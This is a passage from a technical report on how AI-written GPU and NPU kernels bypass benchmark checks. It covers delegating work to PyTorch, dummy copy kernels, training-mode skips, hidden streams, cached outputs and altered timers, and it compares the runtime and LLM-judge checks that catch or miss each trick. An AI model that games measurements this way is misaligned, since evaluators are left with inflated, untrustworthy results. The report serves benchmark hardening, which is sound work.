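observed agreement:  (6 + 405) / 453                             = 0.907
expected by chance:  (14/453)*(40/453) + (439/453)*(413/453)     = 0.886

kappa = (0.907 - 0.886) / (1 - 0.886)                            = 0.18
```

The two judges had low agreement, with a kappa of 0.18. Both flagged only six of the 48 kernels that at least one of them flagged. Zhang and colleagues reviewed those six by hand, confirmed four as hacks and reclassified two as legitimate.

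| Task | Model that wrote the kernel | Speedup | What the kernel did | Verdict after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | Kimi K2.6 | 8.3 | Matched the target values to rows instead of columns | Hack |
| Cumulative product | GPT-5.5 | 4.3 | Stopped when the running product reached zero | Hack |
| Convolution followed by five other steps | GPT-5.5 | 2.2 | Fixed a loop at 64 channels | Legitimate |
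| Vision Transformer | GPT-5.5 | 1.7 | Fixed a loop at 128, the test's embedding size | Legitimate |
| NetVLAD, a method of summarising image features | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | Replaced the last normalisation with a constant factor | Hack |
| LSTM | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0 | Started from zeros instead of random numbers | Hack |

The two legitimate kernels would fail at larger sizes, but the task fixes the sizes, and CUDA programmers often use such constants to help the compiler. Both judges made the same mistake because they were prompted to consider whether a kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs, including other shapes.

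The cumulative product kernel is probably not a hack. It fills the output with zeros, multiplies along each row and stops if the running product becomes exactly zero. Stopping early gives the same answer as continuing if the remaining values are finite. The loop continues to the end in rows whose product never reaches zero, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong to write that the kernel would leave incorrect zeros there. GPT-5.5 gave a better reason for flagging it, which was that the result would differ if an infinity or an invalid value came after the zero. Zhang and colleagues dismissed most of the 34 kernels flagged only by GPT-5.5, because they involved similar edge cases.

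The eight kernels that only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged contained incorrect algebra for transposed convolutions, with errors small enough to pass the tests. The prompt's definition of a speed hack includes a speedup from incorrect outputs, so these flags seem right. The paper's count of four excludes them because it covers only kernels that both judges flagged.

A judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right, therefore depends heavily on what counts as a hack:

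```
Claude Sonnet 4.6, counting only the four confirmed hacks:     4 / 14 = 29%
Claude Sonnet 4.6, also counting the eight incorrect kernels: 12 / 14 = 86%
GPT-5.5, counting only the four confirmed hacks:               4 / 40 = 10%
```

The audit does not give a miss rate. Estimating one would require manually reviewing a sample of the 405 kernels that neither judge flagged.

None of the four confirmed hacks is delegation, and the audit was not designed to find it. The judges check whether the kernel computes the same mathematical function as the reference, and a copy of the reference does. The LSTM submission probably still called PyTorch's LSTM, since its gain of about 2% came entirely from using zeros instead of generating random numbers. EvoKernel's auditor should reject a submission for that call alone, but both judges in this audit objected only to the zeros.

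Zhang and colleagues removed the four hacks by regenerating the kernels from prompts that left out the test inputs and their exact sizes. This would not stop delegation, since a model can copy the reference without knowing anything about the test.

In the audit, GPT-5.5 flagged three kernels it had written and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged one of its own, so neither model always excused its own code. The numbers are too small to rule out leniency, which would matter for Makora, where GPT-5 judges a model trained from GPT-5.

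### What an error rate means in practice

Precision also depends on how common bypasses are. The table shows the results on 1,000 submissions for a hypothetical judge that catches 90% of bypasses and wrongly flags 5% of genuine kernels.

| Bypasses among 1,000 submissions | Bypasses it flags | Honest kernels it flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

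The audit's figures are low partly because the new tests had already removed many of the hacks, so the judges were searching for a few difficult cases among hundreds of legitimate kernels. The same judges might have much higher precision on unfiltered submissions from a model that often copies the reference.

Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict can reduce random errors. If each verdict is wrong with probability e and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong with probability

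```
3 * e^2 * (1 - e) + e^3

e = 10%:   2.8%
```

However, errors caused by the prompt are not independent. Two models misjudged the same fixed loops under the same instruction, and more votes would probably have repeated the mistake. A clearer rule about fixed sizes would have helped more.

The source code alone does not always determine whether a submission delegates. A file with a fallback, for example, delegates only on machines where its kernel fails. In such cases, the harness has to record which kernels launch when the submission runs.

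## Detecting the bypass by watching the code run

An accelerator runs only the kernels that the CPU launches on it, so a harness can record those launches to determine which kernels ran, without predicting it from the source code. Runtime checks of this kind add little overhead, because the harness already runs every submission to test and time it. However, they need the accelerator, and their results apply only to the runs they cover.

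### What a profile contains

A profiler lists the kernels that ran, with the name and duration of each. Suppose a submission for the running example lets PyTorch multiply the matrices and add the bias, and then applies the ReLU in the model's own Triton kernel:

```
def forward(self, x):
    y = torch.addmm(self.b, x, self.W)    # b + x @ W in one call
    return triton_relu(y)
```

The profile would then have two main entries. The times here are invented.

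| Kernel | Author | Time on the device | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix product with bias | A library | 0.97 ms | 97% |
| `triton_relu` | The model | 0.03 ms | 3% |

The profiler reports each kernel's name and running time, but the harness has to work out whether the kernel came from the submission or from a library. This can be awkward for CUDA code, because both kinds reach the GPU through the same driver. The harness can compare the names in the profile with the functions that the submission marks as `__global__`. Triton kernels have their own launch path, which PyTorch's ordinary operators do not use. *Dr. Kernel* cites the relative ease of building runtime safeguards as a reason for working in Triton.

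A Triton kernel in the profile may not be one the model wrote. `torch.compile` also generates Triton kernels, so a submission that only compiled the reference could fill the profile with them. To tell them apart, a harness would match each kernel's name against the functions in the submitted file.

### Recording the launches

KernelGYM, the environment in which *Dr. Kernel* trains and tests its models, modifies Triton's launch path to record every Triton kernel that runs. It also times the submission in both of PyTorch's modes, training and evaluation. In simplified form, the check is:

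```
for mode in [training, evaluation]:
    put ModelNew in this mode
    launched[mode] = []
    run forward and time it
        # every Triton launch adds a name to launched[mode]

if launched[training] and launched[evaluation] are both empty:
    mark the submission as incorrect
```

KernelGYM uses both modes because of submissions like the one described earlier, which skipped its computation whenever `self.training` was true.

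The last two lines of the pseudocode depend on how one reads the paper's rule for rejecting a submission that "executes no Triton kernel in either mode". This most naturally means that a kernel in one mode is enough to pass, but it could also mean that a submission needs a kernel in both modes.

| Where a Triton kernel runs | One mode is enough | Both modes need a kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Both modes | Passes | Passes |
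| Evaluation only | Passes | Fails |
| Training only | Passes | Fails |
| Neither mode | Fails | Fails |

The paper's own example fails either way because it never calls its kernel. The readings differ on a submission that does honest work in one mode only:

```
def forward(self, x):
    if self.training:
        return torch.empty(x.shape[0], self.W.shape[1])
    return linear_relu_launch(x, self.W, self.b)
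```

This file passes if the check only has to succeed in one mode. The trick then produces a gain if the harness tests the output in evaluation mode and takes the speedup from training mode. Using the slower of the two modes' times would remove the gain.

Recording kernel launches handles several cases that static rules can't. If the condition in a "ghost optimization" always selects the library branch, the record stays empty, however plausible the unused branch looks. The record is also empty when the code inherits `forward` from the reference. A file with a fallback passes only on machines where its kernel launches.

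*Dr. Kernel* criticises the language-model judge that Woo and colleagues use as imprecise, and presents execution-based checking as the more rigorous alternative. The launch record is more exact, but it shows only that a Triton kernel ran, not whether the kernel did the required work, which is what the judge has to assess.

A dummy kernel exploits that difference. Take the version of the running example in which PyTorch computes the whole layer and `triton_copy` copies the result:

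```
output matches the reference:      yes
launched[training]:                [triton_copy]
launched[evaluation]:              [triton_copy]
verdict:                           correct
```

A kernel also passes if it adds zero or if the module discards its output. This follows from the rule as *Dr. Kernel* states it, but the paper does not test the rule on dummy kernels.

### Measuring each kernel's share

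The durations in the profile allow a stricter check. *Dr. Kernel* calculates

```
share = time in the submitted kernels / total kernel time on the device
```

The paper's example of lazy optimization, with a share of 0.014%, passes the launch check but stands out immediately on this measure.

The table gives the formula's results for four versions of the running example. The times are again invented. The library takes 0.97 ms for the product and bias, a ReLU or a copy takes 0.03 ms, and the model's complete kernel takes 1.00 ms.

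| Submission | Submitted kernels | Library kernels | Share | Required work the kernel contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kernel for the whole layer | 1.00 ms | 0 ms | 100% | All of it |
| Custom ReLU after the library's product | 0.03 ms | 0.97 ms | 3% | The ReLU |
| Copy of the library's finished output | 0.03 ms | 1.00 ms | 2.9% | None |
| Complete kernel, output discarded | 1.00 ms | 1.00 ms | 50% | None |

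The custom ReLU and the copy have almost the same share because each reads y once and writes it once, and moving the data takes most of the time. The profile therefore cannot distinguish a small contribution from none. The discarded kernel looks much better in the profile than the custom ReLU, although it contributes less.

A low share is good evidence that code outside the submitted kernels took most of the time, though whether that is a fault depends on the task's rules. A high share is weaker evidence that the submitted kernels did the required work, as the discarded kernel shows.

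For a strict task, the kernel names in the profile are more useful than the percentage of time. A library kernel that multiplies matrices breaks the rules even if it takes 1% of the time, but one that fills a new tensor with zeros is harmless because the rules allow the glue code to allocate memory.

The definition of delegation suggests a more direct experiment, suppressing the submitted kernel to see whether the output changes. If the module discards the kernel's result, the output stays correct, which reveals the bypass. The experiment is less useful when the kernel only copies data. `triton_copy` writes to a new tensor, so suppressing it leaves that tensor unfilled and makes the kernel look essential. To detect the copy, the harness would have to replace the kernel with one that passes its data through, which requires knowing which input matches which output.

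### Tying the score to the NPU

CANN Bench, Huawei's benchmark for Ascend NPUs, combines several runtime defences. Gao and colleagues base them on four requirements:

- The time must come from the submitted kernel.
- The work must stay on the NPU.
- The submission must return finished tensors, which the evaluator checks for every test case.
- The evaluator must keep control of the clock and the profiler.

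The requirement to stay on the NPU matters because CANN Bench times submissions with a profiler that measures NPU kernels. If a submission moved x to the CPU, computed the layer there and moved the result back, the measured time would leave out most of the work.

A submission can also return an object that resembles a tensor but postpones the computation until something reads its values. The computation then runs when the evaluator compares the outputs, outside the timed run. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues check that the returned object has exactly PyTorch's tensor type, because a test that also accepted derived types would let such objects through.

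The harness counters library calls with what the paper lists as "Python/ATen guards". Gao and colleagues do not publish what triggers them, but PyTorch's structure shows why such a guard can work better than a word search. PyTorch passes `x @ W`, `torch.matmul(x, W)` and `x.matmul(W)` to the same small group of ATen operators, so a guard at that level could stop the matrix product however the model wrote it. The guard would still need a list of operators that glue code may use, such as those that allocate or reshape a tensor. A C++ binding that called a matrix library directly would bypass PyTorch and the guard, but the library's kernel would still appear in a profile.

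Ascend poses a further problem because CANN may already include the operator that the model has to write. A call meant for the submitted GELU kernel, for example, could run Huawei's instead. The profile would show a GELU kernel running on the NPU, and it might be hard to tell whose. On dedicated evaluation machines, Gao and colleagues can configure the software so that calls do not silently reach the preinstalled version. They describe this as a policy for those machines, so someone who runs the benchmark locally does not get the protection automatically.

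When the evaluator cannot trace a correct result to the submitted kernel, it awards no points for speed. A submission that calls CANN's implementation would then drop from about 75 points to

```
20 for compiling + 30 for correct results + 0 for speed = 50
```

unless another check rejects it altogether. An honest kernel that gives correct results but runs extremely slowly also earns little more than 50. The rule removes the reward for the library's speed, but by itself it does not give a bypass a lower score than a poor kernel.

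Gao and colleagues acknowledge gaps. They restrict submissions that use several streams because different versions of the Ascend software do not show all streams reliably. An optional second trial with fresh inputs would expose a submission that stores its first output, but the default leaderboard run uses one trial. Keeping the triggers secret makes them harder to evade but also prevents outsiders from judging how many bypasses the triggers miss.

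*AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer Ascend benchmark from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, has no comparable attribution check in its published description. Its evaluator compiles each candidate, tests the output and uses Huawei's profiler to measure kernel time on the device, averaging the last five of eight runs.

The tasks leave less room for delegation than KernelBench's. An agent starts with a working Ascend C kernel and has to make it faster. The instructions allow it to edit only the listed kernel source files, so it has no PyTorch module to rewrite. A kernel that is no faster than the original gets a main score of zero. Many of the originals come from CANN's operator libraries, so calling the library's version would give a speedup of about 1 and no gain in score. Delegation could still raise the score if another library routine were faster than the starting kernel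 and the agent found a way to call it from the files it may edit. Neither the correctness test nor the timing would detect this.

### Comparing the time with the hardware's limit

A harness can also compare the measured time with the shortest time the chip allows, which the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab put at about 0.138 ms for a product of two 4,096 × 4,096 BF16 matrices on an H100. The figure barely changes for the running example, because the bias and the ReLU add only about 34 million operations to the product's 137 billion, and a fused kernel can do them before it stores the result.

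Suppose a harness records these invented times for the layer:

| Submission | Recorded time | Verdict at a limit of 0.138 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Honest kernel | 0.25 ms | Possible |
| Library product, then a copy kernel | 0.22 ms | Possible |
| Kernel on a stream that the timer misses | 0.01 ms | Impossible |
| Kernel that computes half of the output | 0.15 ms | Possible |

Only the false time fails the check. Delegation passes because the library really does the arithmetic. The incomplete kernel passes because skipping half the work did not bring its time below the limit, so the correctness test has to catch it.

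Gao and colleagues calculate a similar limit for each of CANN Bench's 1,060 test cases. Their model of the Ascend 910B2 has six kinds of unit that can work at the same time, including one for matrices, one for vectors and several for moving data. For a given way of writing the kernel, the busiest unit sets the minimum time. The limit is the lowest such minimum over all the ways they consider:

```
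H = min over implementations ( max over units ( work / peak rate ) )
```

Data movement determines the limit in 63% of cases, vector arithmetic in 26% and matrix arithmetic in 11%. A rule based only on the amount of arithmetic would therefore set the limit too low in most cases and accept some impossibly short times.

The speed score for a case compares the submission's time T with this limit and with B, the time of the baseline:

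```
score = (B - H) / ((T - H) + (B - H))

B = 100, H = 40, T = 100:    60 / (60 + 60)  = 0.5
B = 100, H = 40, T = 20:     60 / (-20 + 60) = 1.5
```

The times are invented and given in microseconds. A submission at the baseline's speed scores 0.5 and one at the limit scores 1. The impossible time of 20 scores 1.5, because Gao and colleagues do not cap the score and instead flag the case for review. Contrary to what they write, the formula is not always well-defined beyond the limit. If B is 50 and H is 40, a recorded time of 30 makes the denominator zero, and a shorter time gives a negative score. A reviewer therefore has to decide the case before the score enters a ranking.

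A time below the limit does not prove cheating either. Gao and colleagues list a faulty limit and a gap in their model of the chip as other possible causes, and a more efficient mathematical method can also beat the limit. In the diagonal-matrix task described earlier, the steps in the reference add up to 137 billion operations. Scaling the rows directly only requires reading one matrix and writing another, which takes about 0.02 ms for BF16 matrices on an H100. With a limit of 0.138 ms, based on the reference's operation count, that correct answer would be flagged as impossible. The limit has to be based on the fastest way to compute the function in the lowest precision the task permits.

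### Which check catches which form

The next table compares these checks with two static checks from the previous section. It assumes a Triton submission for the running example and a task that requires submitted kernels to compute the whole layer. The operator guard rejects any run in which PyTorch computes the product, the bias or the ReLU, and the time-share check rejects a share below 50%.

The entries come from the checks' definitions, not from tests. "Yes" under the LLM auditor means that its question covers the form, but the auditor may still answer wrongly.

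| Form | Reachability analysis | LLM auditor | Launch recording | Operator guard | Time share | Hardware limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference, no kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kernel that nothing calls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| `forward` inherited from the reference | Depends on which class it reads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fallback after the kernel fails to compile | No | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
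| Branch that never reaches the kernel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copy kernel after PyTorch's result | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kernel whose output the module discards | No | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the kernel's speed | No |
| Custom ReLU, library product | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Empty kernel that returns leftover memory | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Real kernel on a stream the timer misses | No | No | No | No | No | Usually |

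The launch record catches the fallbacks and dead branches that reachability analysis misses, but any kernel that actually runs passes both checks. The operator guard covers every form of delegation in the table because each one uses PyTorch for some of the required work. It misses direct library calls from C++, which are rare in Triton files but easy to make from a CUDA binding, so for CUDA the guard needs to be combined with a profile.

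A kernel can have a high share of device time without doing the required work. An empty kernel, for example, may be the only kernel on the device, so it accounts for 100% of a very short time. Comparing that time with the hardware limit exposes the bypass, because the time is too short for the required arithmetic.

### Hardening the checks

Each of these rules covers shortcuts that somebody anticipated. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated the search for the rest with three agents in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. A hacker tries to get a high score without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the harness to block the exploit, and a solver then checks that an ordinary solution still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

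Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench's Level 1 with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. The hacker could read the harness's source code, and fixers working on different tasks shared their patches. They then tested the result on a matrix-multiplication task, using stronger models that could not see the checks. In some attacks the models followed one of 15 published exploits, and in others they had no hints.

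| Test | Original harness | Hardened harness |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro with hints that succeeded | 62% | 0% |
| Attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints that succeeded | 76% | 0% |
| Attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 without hints that succeeded | 61% | 0% |
| Ordinary solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro that passed | 98% | 98% |
| Ordinary solutions by Claude Opus 4.7 that passed | 90% | 92% |

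Giving the hacker access to the source code and having the fixers share patches both helped. Without either, 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks with hints still succeeded. This suggests that benchmark developers should let their own attackers read the checks, even if they hide the checks from the models they evaluate.

The hardened harness in the table includes a repair that Zhong and colleagues added after the loop finished. The loop's final version blocked every attack but also rejected every ordinary solution. One patch had disabled the PyTorch utility that compiles CUDA kernels from a Python file. To save time, the researchers had used KernelBench's reference solution in place of a solver agent, and it continued to pass because it never calls that utility. They later asked a fixer to relax the two checks that were too strict, and the attacks still failed.

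Relaxing those checks earlier, after the fifth iteration, raised the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks without hints from 0% to 61%. By the eighth iteration, other patches had fixed the same vulnerabilities.

The loop was less successful on Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks. Across 77 tasks, attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%, but the share of ordinary solutions that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. KernelBench's tasks share one harness, so a patch for one usually helps the others, whereas Terminal Bench's tasks have less in common.

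The 0% figure on KernelBench does not apply to plain delegation. Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12x, which a copy of the reference would not reach. They also treated a solution built on cuBLAS as legitimate. Using the reference as the solver made the loop even less likely to start rejecting delegation, because a patch that required a submitted kernel would have rejected the reference, and the loop would then have discarded the patch.

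The same method could target delegation with two changes. Any attack that passed without a kernel doing the required work would have to count as a success, regardless of its speed, and the solver would have to write real kernels.

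## How common the bypass is

The checks described above give widely varying rates of delegation, even for a single model. One study classed about 10% of AutoTriton's code for single-operator tasks as hacking. Another found that AutoTriton produced correct outputs for 94 of 100 chained tasks but solved only one without breaking the rules. Most of this variation comes from what each study treats as a bypass and whether it counts submissions or tasks.

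### The same models, scored twice

Woo and colleagues scored the same models with and without their check for delegation. Each model had ten attempts at every task in KernelBench Levels 1 and 2. Without the check, a task counts as solved if at least one attempt gives the right output on five random inputs. With the check, that attempt must also pass the linter and the language-model judge. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

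| Model | Level 1, with the check | Level 1, without | Level 2, with the check | Level 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 57 | 87 | 1 | 94 |
| Qwen3-14B | 35 | 35 | 1 | 77 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 | 67 | 2 | 68 |
| Claude 3.7 | 63 | 73 | 14 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 74 | 14 | 79 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 81 | 87 | 15 | 81 |
| TritonRL, first trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 78 | 81 | 23 | 77 |

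These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. TritonRL also has an advantage over the others, because it was trained with rewards from the same checker that scores it here.

On Level 1, the check reduces the number of solved tasks by 30 for AutoTriton, by 10 for Claude 3.7 and by none for Qwen3-14B. On Level 2, it removes most of every model's score and changes the ranking. AutoTriton drops from the highest score in the table to a tie for the lowest.

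The gap may leave out the simplest bypass, a plain copy of the reference with no Triton code. Woo and colleagues write that the scores without the check omit the functionality test, but they don't say whether those scores still require the marker `@triton.jit`. If they do, such a copy fails with or without the check, so the gap doesn't include it.

### From tasks to submissions

A gap of 30 points does not mean that 30% of AutoTriton's submissions delegate. A task falls into the gap when at least one of ten attempts gives the right output and every attempt that does so fails the check. Suppose that each attempt at a task produces a right output that passes the check with probability h, and a right output that fails the check with probability d. If the attempts are independent, the two scores are

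```
with the check:      1 - (1 - h)^10
without the check:   1 - (1 - h - d)^10
```

| h | d | Score with the check | Score without the check | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 65% | 65 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 65% | 25 |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | 99.99% | 3 |

The model in the last row delegates three times as often as the one in the first row, but its gap is only 3 points. Its genuine kernels already solve almost every task, so the delegated answers add little. A large gap therefore reflects how many tasks lack a genuine solution as much as it reflects the number of bypasses.

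The published figures do put limits on the rate per attempt. Each task in the gap needs at least one right output that failed the check. AutoTriton's gap of 30 tasks on Level 1 thus requires at least 30 such outputs among its 1,000 attempts, or 3%. For an upper limit, Woo and colleagues also report how many submissions pass the check when each model has a single attempt. AutoTriton's pass rate on Level 1 was 65%, so at most about 35% of its attempts can have been right outputs that failed the check. The same reasoning gives these ranges:

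| Model | Level 1, share of attempts | Level 2, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 3% to 35% | 9.3% to 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% to 20% | 7.6% to 95% |
| Claude 3.7 | 1% to 21% | 5.1% to 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.5% to 17% | 6.5% to 93% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.6% to 21% | 6.6% to 91% |

The upper limits are approximate. They are all whole numbers, so they probably come from one attempt at each of 100 tasks, and chance alone could move each by several points. They also include submissions that failed the check and gave wrong outputs, which get no credit under either score. The Level 2 ranges are so wide that little can be concluded from them except that delegation there is not rare.

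### Why chained tasks widen the gap

Each extra operator in a task gives a submission another chance to break the judge's first rule, which forbids leaving any of the core computation to PyTorch. If a model wrote each operator as a kernel with probability 80%, independently of the others, the share of submissions with no operator left over would fall quickly:

```
1 operator:     0.8        = 80%
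3 operators:    0.8^3      = 51%
5 operators:    0.8^5      = 33%
```

In practice, a model's choices about which operators to write are not independent, because it tends to leave the hardest one to PyTorch. Woo and colleagues print a submission from TritonRL's training for a graph neural network layer, which applies one linear transformation to each node's features and another to the features of its neighbours. The model wrote a complete Triton kernel for linear transformations and used it for both, but it gathered the neighbours' features with `torch.bmm`, PyTorch's batched matrix multiplication. Woo and colleagues classify the code as invalid. Under this report's definition it is partial delegation, even though the model wrote two of the three matrix products.

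Chained tasks are also harder to solve without the bypass. GPT-OSS had at least one submission that passed the check on 39% of the Level 2 tasks, but at least one that passed and also gave the right output on only 15%. The low scores with the check therefore reflect both submissions that left operators to PyTorch and failed attempts to implement the whole chain.

The prompt probably contributes too, because it lets the model leave operators unchanged. Woo and colleagues also trained small models on answers that GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1 gave under a stricter instruction to replace as many operators as possible. The comparison below shows Level 2 scores before any reinforcement learning.

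| Model | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 15% | 81% |
| Small model trained on GPT-OSS's answers | 13% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14% | 79% |
| Small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 13% | 67% |

The small model that learned from GPT-OSS solved nearly as many tasks without the bypass as GPT-OSS did, and produced far fewer correct outputs that failed the check. The stricter instruction may explain the second difference, but it had much less effect on DeepSeek-R1, so it is at most part of the explanation.

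PyTorch's compiler divides work in the same way. KernelBook, a dataset that several projects use for training, pairs PyTorch programs with Triton code. In one entry that Woo and colleagues reproduce, the Triton code calls a library for the convolution and uses a Triton kernel only to add the bias. This is a sensible way to run a convolution, but they call the code invalid because it doesn't implement the convolution in Triton. A model trained on such examples will learn partial delegation as the normal form of a Triton program.

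### AutoTriton under a different check

*Dr. Kernel* reports that about 10% of the code AutoTriton generated for Level 1 was hacking cases. In Woo and colleagues' results, the gap for the same model and level is 30 points. The two figures are compatible for three reasons.

The 10% seems to be a share of generated programs, while the gap is a share of tasks after ten attempts. If each attempt had a 10% chance of being a hack, 65% of tasks would have at least one hack among ten attempts. A task would count toward the gap only if a hack gave the right output and no genuine attempt did. The 10% is also within the range of 3% to 35% calculated above.

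*Dr. Kernel*'s check is narrower, too. It rejects only submissions that run no Triton kernel, while Woo and colleagues' judge also rejects copy kernels, incomplete kernels, partial delegation and some slow but genuine kernels.

Finally, one project tests the code by running it and the other inspects the source, so their results can differ for a file with a fallback that never runs.

The definition matters even more on Level 2. *Dr. Kernel* counts 30.6% of AutoTriton's submissions as correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, and all of these had passed its hacking check. In Woo and colleagues' test, ten attempts per task produced an acceptable solution to only one task in a hundred. Differences in hardware and sampling could explain some of this gap, but hardly one this large.

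Partial delegation is the most likely explanation. A program that keeps PyTorch's convolution and adds a Triton kernel for the last step passes the first check and fails the second. AutoTriton's sharp drop at the 1.2 speed threshold, which pointed to lazy optimization, is consistent with this explanation. Copy kernels would also pass the first check, but they are less likely to have matched PyTorch's speed.

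A large part of AutoTriton's 93-point gap on Level 2 therefore probably comes from code that KernelBench's rules permit. The whole gap counts as cheating only if writing a kernel for three operators out of four is also cheating.

### How far to trust the judge

Woo and colleagues do not report how often their judge is wrong, but their scores suggest that the linter and the judge together miss few of AutoTriton's bypasses. AutoTriton produced correct outputs for 94 of the Level 2 tasks, and only one task had an output that also passed this combined check. If the check had missed 5% of bypasses, about five of these tasks would have passed, or more if several attempts at the same task had given correct outputs.

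The scores say much less about honest kernels that the judge rejected by mistake. Random errors of this kind would have a limited effect, because each model has ten attempts. For a task on which 10% of attempts are honest and correct, a judge that wrongly rejects one honest kernel in five would lower the score only moderately:

```
no wrong rejections:        1 - 0.90^10 = 65%
20% wrongly rejected:       1 - 0.92^10 = 57%
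```

Consistent errors would do more damage. If the judge always rejected kernels that leave a small step to Python, such as the final division in the mean-squared-error kernel, it would also reject any further attempts in the same style. Someone would have to review a sample of its rejections by hand to find out whether it does this.

### A rejection rate without delegation

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate per submission, but for kinds of gaming other than the bypass. It is NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 kernel tasks taken from 124 AI models. Several agents worked on each task, and after every round their valid solutions became starting points for the next group of agents. Runtime checks and a language-model judge rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, which implies a total of about 4,060.

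| Kind of gaming | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altering the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work on streams that the timer misses | 100 | 2.5% |
| Storing an output and returning it during timed runs | 67 | 1.6% |
| Three rarer kinds, including hidden threads | 29 | 0.7% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other four from the total.

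Delegation is not among these kinds, because the benchmark does not forbid it. The evaluator accepts programs built on cuBLAS and cuDNN. The agents that produced the benchmark's baselines could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, so they normally called PyTorch's operators. A submission that computed the running example with `torch.relu(x @ W + b)` would be valid but would probably score poorly for speed.

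Lin and colleagues mention the closest case but don't give a count. Some submissions contained compiled machine code stored as text, which the program loaded when it ran. Nobody reading the source could tell what that code computed, so it could have been the agent's own kernel or a copy of somebody else's.

The 14.5% also depends on a disputed rule about lower precision. The benchmark allows it only when the input and output types match and the result stays within tight tolerances. Without the precision cases, the total falls to 330 submissions, or about 8%. The submissions were also not independent, since a trick that escaped detection in one round could reach the next group of agents as an example. The developers had already removed tasks whose wording an agent could exploit, which would have lowered the rate.

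Lin and colleagues do not say which model the agents used. Their figure is good evidence that agents under pressure to produce fast kernels often game the measurement, but it does not show how many would delegate if the rules required a new kernel.

### Gains that disappear on hidden tasks

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports the highest percentage, with 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations counted as reward hacking, compared with 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithmic problems. The agents repeatedly revised code to improve its results on a public set of evaluations. The researchers counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it improved those results but not the results on a hidden set. The study covered three frontier models and five agent configurations.

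The share rose with more revision, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Both figures are below 73.8%, so they probably pool the two benchmarks. Asking the agent to criticise its own work, at random or after a sudden jump in the public score, reduced the KernelBench figure by 17 to 19 points in some cases. It had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and sometimes increased the hacking.

Under this definition, an honest mistake can count as reward hacking while a plain bypass counts as genuine optimisation. Suppose an agent writes a complete kernel for the running example and tunes its tile sizes to the matrices in the public evaluations. If the kernel gains 20% on those matrices and nothing on the hidden ones, it counts as reward hacking, although the agent wrote every operator. If the agent instead replaces its kernel with one fast cuBLASLt call, the gain appears on both sets, so the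 optimisation counts as genuine.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure for large programming tasks such as databases and operating-system kernels. It subtracts the pass rate on hidden tests from the pass rate on visible ones. A measure like this would show no gap when a model delegates the work to a library operator, because the operator is correct on both sets of tests.

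The table applies the four definitions used for kernels to the same submissions. The entries follow from the definitions, not from tests.

| Submission | Woo and colleagues | *Dr. Kernel* | Lin and colleagues | *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference, no kernel | Counts | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Library product, custom ReLU | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Counts only if the gain is limited to the public set |
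| Library result, then a copy kernel | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count unless it gains speed on the public set |
| Genuine kernel that gains only on the public set | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| Genuine kernel with too little precision | No rule against it | No rule against it | Counts | Counts only if the gain is limited to the public set |

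No kind of submission in the table counts under all four definitions, so averaging 10%, 14.5% and 73.8%, or quoting them as a range for one behaviour, would be meaningless.

### Models of 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested seven recent models in May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had five attempts at each task. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one model wrote a kernel that passed the usual tests but failed when the researchers changed the input values. Of these 35 tasks, 26 were in Level 1, seven in Level 2 and two in Level 3.

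The count includes ordinary numerical errors. One GPT-5.5 kernel, for example, calculated a variance by subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers, which loses accuracy as the inputs grow. Like the researchers' audit of fast kernels, the count leaves out delegation, because a library operator gives the right answer for any input.

In Zhang and colleagues' examples, recent models still delegate when the prompt allows it. One Level 2 task applies a bias, two activation functions and a normalisation to a matrix product. GPT-5.5 left the matrix product to cuBLAS and wrote one kernel for everything after it. With 16-bit numbers, the program ran 1.7 times as fast as PyTorch. This is reasonable engineering, but it counts as partial delegation under a strict rule.

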